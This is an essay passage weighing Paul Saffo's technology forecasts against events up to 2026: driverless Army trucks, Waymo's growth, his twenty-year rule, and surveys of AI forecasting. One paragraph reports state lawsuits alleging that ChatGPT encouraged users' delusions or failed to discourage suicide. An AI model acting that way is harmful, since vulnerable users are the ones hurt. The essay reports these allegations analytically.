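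Defense Daily's *Army Picks Carnegie Robotics To Be Autonomy Provider For Heavy Logistics Trucks* reports that the Army has since chosen one supplier, Carnegie Robotics, and aims to give prototypes to a unit by the middle of fiscal year 2027. The convoy Saffo described exists in trials. The U.S. Army's *The Future is now at JRTC* describes soldiers in one truck leading four unmanned ones, and says a refined version for nine followers is due in the 2030s. The Army is also testing commercial self-driving vehicles on bases in Georgia and Texas, but *The Army is testing self-driving vehicles at bases in Georgia and Texas* (Nieberg, 2026) explains that these are for moving soldiers and supplies around a base.

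Google's cars were weak evidence for Saffo's forecast about army trucks. The cars ran on routes that Google had mapped in advance, with two people aboard to deal with trouble. John Leonard, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American in 2011 that this was very different from turning a robot loose with little prior information. Military trucks may have to cross ground that nobody has mapped recently and that an enemy may be altering. Following a human driver makes the task easier, but the Army still had to find a design it trusted and the money to buy it. Saffo assumed that a change he could clearly foresee would come soon, a mistake he warned car buyers against in the same article.

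Saffo thought that cars would take over the driving gradually, until people would "hardly notice" when the cars no longer needed them. Driver aids have improved much as he expected, and adaptive cruise control has spread from luxury cars to cheap ones. But Waymo's cars, whose passengers do notice the empty driver's seat, did not evolve from these aids. They came from a Google project that grew out of the DARPA races, employed many engineers who had competed in them, and aimed to build a car that needed no driver.

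A 1995 experiment helps explain why the gradual path was slow. A project called No Hands Across America sent an autonomous vehicle across the United States, and it covered 98.2% of the way without human intervention. That is an excellent result for a driver aid, because the driver can handle the other 1.8%, but a driverless taxi can't use such a system at all. Leonard said that the remaining cases require common sense, and that no amount of advance mapping would supply it.

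Waymo runs a service without having completely solved this problem by mapping one city at a time and keeping people on call. In the third quarter of 2026, its remote staff helped stopped cars in California 161,824 times, or about four times per 100 rides. This works for a taxi company, which can choose where it operates and spread the cost of the staff over a fleet, but it suits private owners less well because they expect to drive anywhere. Private cars may therefore still become autonomous by the route Saffo described, and robotaxis conflict only with his forecast of which route would produce autonomous cars first.

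### Whether the takeoff came

The earlier decades Saffo described had ended with the personal computer and the Web. Robots had not taken off on that scale by 2010, when just eight driverless cars astonished him.

The number of robot cars did grow quickly after that, from Google's eight to Waymo's 4,000 in sixteen years. That is an average of about 47% a year, close to the early growth rate in the worked example of the S-curve. The numbers were easy to overlook until recently. Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than triple its 2024 total.

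Waymo's expansion still depends on outside funding. Waymo is part of a division of Alphabet, Google's parent company, that also includes several smaller businesses. The division lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. In October Waymo announced that it had borrowed $5 billion.

Humanoid robots are at an earlier stage than driverless cars. Companies have tried them on car production lines, where, unlike Stanley in the 2005 race, they have to do useful work. Like that race, these trials are evidence of what the machines can do, but they don't show how many humanoids are at work.

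Saffo was right that the races were important, but he badly misjudged how soon robots would spread. His own twenty-year rule, which he repeated in the same 2008 talk, would have given him a better date. Twenty years from the first desert race is 2024, and Waymo's rides more than tripled the following year.

The twenty-year rule fits driverless cars only if the count starts in 2004. Researchers already had crude cars that followed painted lines in about 1970, and counting from then gives 1990, when the military was paying for slow, clumsy prototypes. Starting with No Hands Across America in 1995 gives 2015, when the public still couldn't hail a driverless taxi. Saffo's older thirty-year version of the rule would fit a 1995 start, since it gives 2025.

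Saffo counts the computer mouse from Engelbart's successful demonstration in 1968, and the nearest equivalent for driverless cars is the 1995 drive across America. There is also a case for starting in 2004, because the races led directly to Google's project, but nobody finished that year's race. A forecaster who can pick the starting date after a technology has succeeded, and choose between twenty years and thirty, can make the rule fit almost any successful technology.

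## Saffo on machine intelligence and how AI's record fits his rule

Saffo has given rough dates for robots and driverless cars, but apparently never for an AI as capable as a person. He could have given one in September 2007, when he spoke in San Francisco at the Singularity Summit, named after the hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and the future becomes impossible to foresee. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, reported that other speakers gave dates. Peter Voss, founder of Adaptive A.I., thought AI would "almost certainly" arrive in less than ten years and quite likely in less than five. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected it before 2030.

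According to the Long Now Foundation's *all watched over by machines of loving grace*, Saffo complained that artists and poets show the technological future almost entirely as bad, and warned that people who can imagine only an awful future will get one. He read the audience the one cheerful work he could find, Richard Brautigan's 1960s poem about mammals and computers living in harmony. Saffo was trying to influence the future, which is odd for a forecaster, whose job is to observe.

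Cannon (2008), in *Convergence 08 Paul Saffo Keynote*, noted that Saffo again warned against bunching future events together, since history has long dull stretches, when he addressed a conference on converging technologies in November 2008. Voss had bunched events together at the summit when he imagined AIs doing the work of 100,000 PhD scientists on ageing, day and night. But he had a reason to, because if AI can do research, its arrival brings other inventions forward and shortens the dull stretches between them. Saffo's warning is good advice when each development faces its own delays, but it is much weaker when one development can speed up the rest.

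### Essays without a date

In *What Will Be The Place Of Humans In A World*, Saffo (2015) divided AI into two kinds. Narrow AIs, which had existed for decades, each do a single job such as flying an airliner or controlling traffic. Robust AIs would be far more capable and autonomous. Saffo wrote that a world with robust AIs terrified him. A world without them also terrified him, because civilisation was becoming too complex for people to manage alone. He expected that people would have AIs fire weapons and draft policies long before any superintelligence appeared.

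The essay gives no dates, but it predicts an order of events that can be checked. Saffo wrote that people would grant AIs legal standing long before robust AIs arrived. Today's AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If they count as robust, he had the order wrong, since courts do not treat them as persons and Utah passed a law in 2024 denying them personhood. He could reply that they are not robust yet, and he never defined the word precisely enough to settle the matter.

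His most testable claim about AI, from his 2008 essay for Edge, is that machines would become the best forecasters "in the not too distant future". He expected these "prediction engines" to draw on the growing record of what people do online and on data from sensors. The first is a fair description of how language models later learned, but sensor data mattered less. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* compares people and AIs on Metaculus, a website that scores both on the same questions. In May 2026, general-purpose models were approaching the accuracy of the users' combined forecast but were still far behind the site's top professionals. The comparison leaves out software built specially for forecasting, which the article rates higher.

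Saffo's forecast looks good after eighteen years, though "not too distant" could have meant ten years or thirty. Khoja took more risk of being wrong in *AI and Its Consequences*, giving a 60% probability that AIs would meaningfully outperform most trained people at geopolitical forecasting by the end of November 2026.

Saffo gives no date for human-level AI in his essays of 2015, 2025 and 2026, and none appears in accounts of the 2007 and 2008 talks. He came closest in January 2025, when he wrote that academics in 2035 would still be debating whether the latest AIs were intelligent. He called that debate sterile because people treat even ships and kitchen appliances as having minds. This suggests he leaves out the date on purpose because he thinks the question matters little.

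A year later, Saffo (2026) set the question aside more bluntly, telling readers to forget "the hypothetical future of AGIs" (artificial general intelligences) and look at the simple AIs already taking over everyday mental tasks. He argued that every technology brings a loss that people notice too late, as when motors took away silence and electric light took away darkness. He said AI would take away solitude, because people would find its company too tempting to refuse and would come to depend on it as completely as they depend on motors.

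The worry about solitude is older than chatbots. Saffo lists a 1992 essay titled "Solitude—Scarce Resource of the 1990s", so he may have seen the loss of solitude clearly for more than thirty years.

Setting AGI aside follows naturally from his rule. If a distant development is hard to date, a forecaster can do more good by describing the present and near future, but he risks misjudging them. In 2015 Saffo called AIs "primitive" and doubted they had the intelligence of a grasshopper. He used the same word in January 2026, six months after AI systems had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students.

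### "Unprecedented speed"

Saffo (2025) wrote that AI was advancing with "unprecedented speed" and that any precise forecast of its effects was futile, because the most important causes had yet to occur. He repeated his example of the traffic jam, which nobody had predicted, and added that even the most obvious outcomes would arrive in unexpected ways.

His twenty-year rule fits some of this. AI has been a research field since the 1950s, and its steep rise followed a long flat stretch, as on an S-curve, but the wait was far longer than twenty years. If the count starts in 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, the twenty years end in 2032, and more than a billion people were using AI well before then. As with driverless cars, how well the rule fits depends mostly on the choice of starting date.

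The speed is harder to reconcile with his idea that a technology must wait for a generation that grows up with it. Chatbots reached 100 million users within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and most of those users were adults. One reason is that they already had phones and browsers, so they had nothing to buy or install. Another, from Saffo's 2015 essay, is that people readily talk to machines and want someone to talk to. Saffo blamed the usual wait on stubbornness, and people are less stubborn about a technology they welcome as company.

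### The list for 2035

Saffo followed his remark about futile forecasts with a list of events to watch for in 2035. He warned that parts of it were "intentionally misleading", for brevity and to provoke thought, but he didn't say which, so any item that fails could be one of the misleading ones. Some items are jokes, such as a prediction that spellcheckers will still be terrible. Four are serious enough to compare with the evidence from 2026.

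He expected artificial assistants to be everywhere before 2035, giving advice on every part of life. He called this the arrival of Apple's Knowledge Navigator, the video he had once used to illustrate when not to forecast. AI has over a billion users, so his forecast has mostly come true. But it was a safe forecast, because hundreds of millions of people were already using chatbots when he made it.

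He also expected psychologists to become alarmed that people, especially children, trust AI companions more than family or friends. The alarm has come early. Tech Policy Press (2026) reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight US state attorneys general had sued the company in October. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and in some cases assisted in suicide or failed to discourage it. OpenAI points to its protections for young users. The suits are evidence of concern and alleged harm, but they don't show that bonds with AI have become deeper than human ones.

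A third item was that the quality of the AI tutor a family can afford would become the new inequality in education. Trials published in 2026 give this mixed support. In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*, Google DeepMind (2026) found that eight weeks with its tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a typical year's progress, and that stronger students gained most. But in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that access to a tutor lowered final grades at an American university by 0.37 standard deviations. Families have little reason to compete for a tutor that may lower grades. The larger gains among stronger students in Sierra Leone suggest a different inequality, between children who have the same tutor.

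The darkest item was that AI would spread without any credible limit, until anyone with modest technical skills could create new organisms or "perhaps even a homebrew nuke". The claim about AI's spread is holding up. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that the best model anyone can download was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The claim about the bomb is less convincing, because Saffo himself credited the difficulty of securing fissile material with containing nuclear weapons, and a better AI doesn't supply that material. Biology is more worrying because its materials are easier to get.

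### Predictions that came too early

AI's early history is a good example of people expecting a technology too soon. *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* collects the best-known cases. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 he predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, and they still can't do all of it. Two years later Marvin Minsky, another founder, said people would substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence "within a generation". But a collection of failed predictions can't show how often predictions failed.

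*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a broader sample. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, which had organised the 2007 summit, searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a time for its arrival. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint of any range. The dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. Experts had made 62 of the predictions, by the pair's classification, and other people 33. Of the expert predictions, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the others. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else, and that recent predictions looked much like the 15 that had already failed.

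The comparison with non-experts was a mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) traced it to a spreadsheet error, and Sotala (2016) agreed, explaining that he had coded the data one way and its meaning was then misunderstood. The clustering doesn't depend on the expert and non-expert labels, since 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) from both groups combined fall in the same ten-year window.

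AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* gives a reason to doubt that predictions have always put AI twenty years away. Donald Michie surveyed 63 researchers in the early 1970s, and their answers were already close to contemporary views. Public predictions, which make up most of the 2012 sample, tend to be more optimistic than researchers' survey answers. Most of the 95 predictions also hadn't come due by 2012. For example, a 2005 prediction that AI was 25 years away doesn't come due until 2030.

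Armstrong and Sotala's explanation for the disagreement has held up better than their comparison. People forecast well when they quickly learn whether they were right, and forecasters of human-level AI get no such feedback. People can also estimate how long hard work will take, but not how long it will take someone to have a new idea. Armstrong and Sotala illustrated this with two famous mathematical problems, both then unsolved, the Riemann hypothesis and P versus NP. They took the age of the Riemann hypothesis as a hint that a solution probably wasn't close. Mathematicians used AI to prove the hypothesis in November 2026, while P versus NP remains open.

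### Predictions that came too late

More recent forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI would improve. In 2016 AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, and its collaborators surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. Together they gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. They thought AI would need about 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a hard mathematics contest for American undergraduates. Nine years later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model that scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper. The best human score was 90.

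The same researchers were sometimes too optimistic about physical work. They expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee in under six years, but by the end of 2022 no robot could.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 respondents, who gave machines even odds of outdoing people at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey the year before. They expected AI to take more than twenty years to solve a mathematical problem of the rank of the Riemann hypothesis, but it took three. When asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same question as the one about tasks, they gave a date of 2116. The gap of about seventy years suggests that these dates are loose impressions rather than calculations.

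The Forecasting Research Institute ran a stricter test. Between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, it recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. They made forecasts alone and then in teams whose members tried to persuade one another. The institute later compared their forecasts with what happened. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. On three standard tests of language models, the superforecasters gave the models between a 7% and 20% chance of scoring as high as they later did, and the experts gave them between 21% and 44%.

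Over seventy years, AI's record looks like Saffo's pattern, with enthusiasm in the 1960s and surprise in the 2020s. But Amara's law is that people underestimate technology in the long run, and the superforecasters were looking only three years ahead. They also weren't the despondent enthusiasts Saffo describes. They probably assumed that the next few years would resemble the last few, which is usually right. Someone who had followed the cowboy's saying and pushed the superforecasters' dates back further would have done worse.

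### Capability and diffusion

Medals and test scores are evidence of what a system can do, while Saffo's rule is mainly about diffusion, the spread of a technology into ordinary use. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely on this distinction in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They separate the invention of new methods, such as language models, from the development of products, the decision to adopt them, and their diffusion through the economy. They argue that each stage has its own limits on speed. They therefore expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, as electricity did, even if the methods improve quickly. This is their median expectation, and they admit they can't be certain.

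Evidence from programming gives them some support. In research that MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. These programmers had already adopted AI, so reluctance to use it can't explain the gap. The delay more likely moved to the work around coding, such as deciding what to build and checking that it works. The 180% is an upper figure, so the typical gap may be smaller.

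The reply is weaker for effects that don't need many users. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is complete once mathematicians have checked it, whether or not anyone else uses AI, and the weapons on Saffo's 2035 list would need only one user.

AI research is the most important case of this kind, because the companies that build AI are also among its first users. OpenAI (2026), in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, reported that its agents were given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and completed an estimated 46% of them without help in October, up from 23% in March. In the scenario described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, coding agents speed up AI research in 2027, AI passes the human level in the middle of that year, and superintelligence follows by early 2028.

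A simple model shows why such a process could move faster than an ordinary forecast predicts. In the early part of an S-curve, the growth rate is nearly constant, so each doubling takes about as long as the last. Suppose instead that the growth rate rises in proportion to capability, because better AI does better research. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes two years, the next takes one, the one after that takes six months, and every later doubling happens within four years of the start. No real process could follow this formula to the end, since experiments take time and computers cost money. The slowest tasks may also hold back the rest, since OpenAI's agents have a 79% success rate at monitoring training runs but 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

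The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi rejects forecasts of this kind for 2030 as baseless, arguing that nobody can specify what a machine would have to do to build one smarter than people. Häggström (2026) replies in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* that her argument is too broad, because it would rule out forecasting any invention before someone knew how to make it. He is right, but her point still counts against confident dates. If progress depends on ideas nobody has had yet, such a machine could arrive earlier or later than predicted, so we can't rely on 2030 or rule it out.

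Narayanan and Kapoor reject a fast takeoff, so they don't try to look beyond the slower change they expect. Their four stages explain why the public may wait decades for the full effects of an invention, but they don't limit how quickly a company can improve a system it uses mainly to build the next one. The leading companies already have stronger models than they sell, so a forecaster who saw AI spreading slowly outside those companies would learn little about how capable their internal models were.
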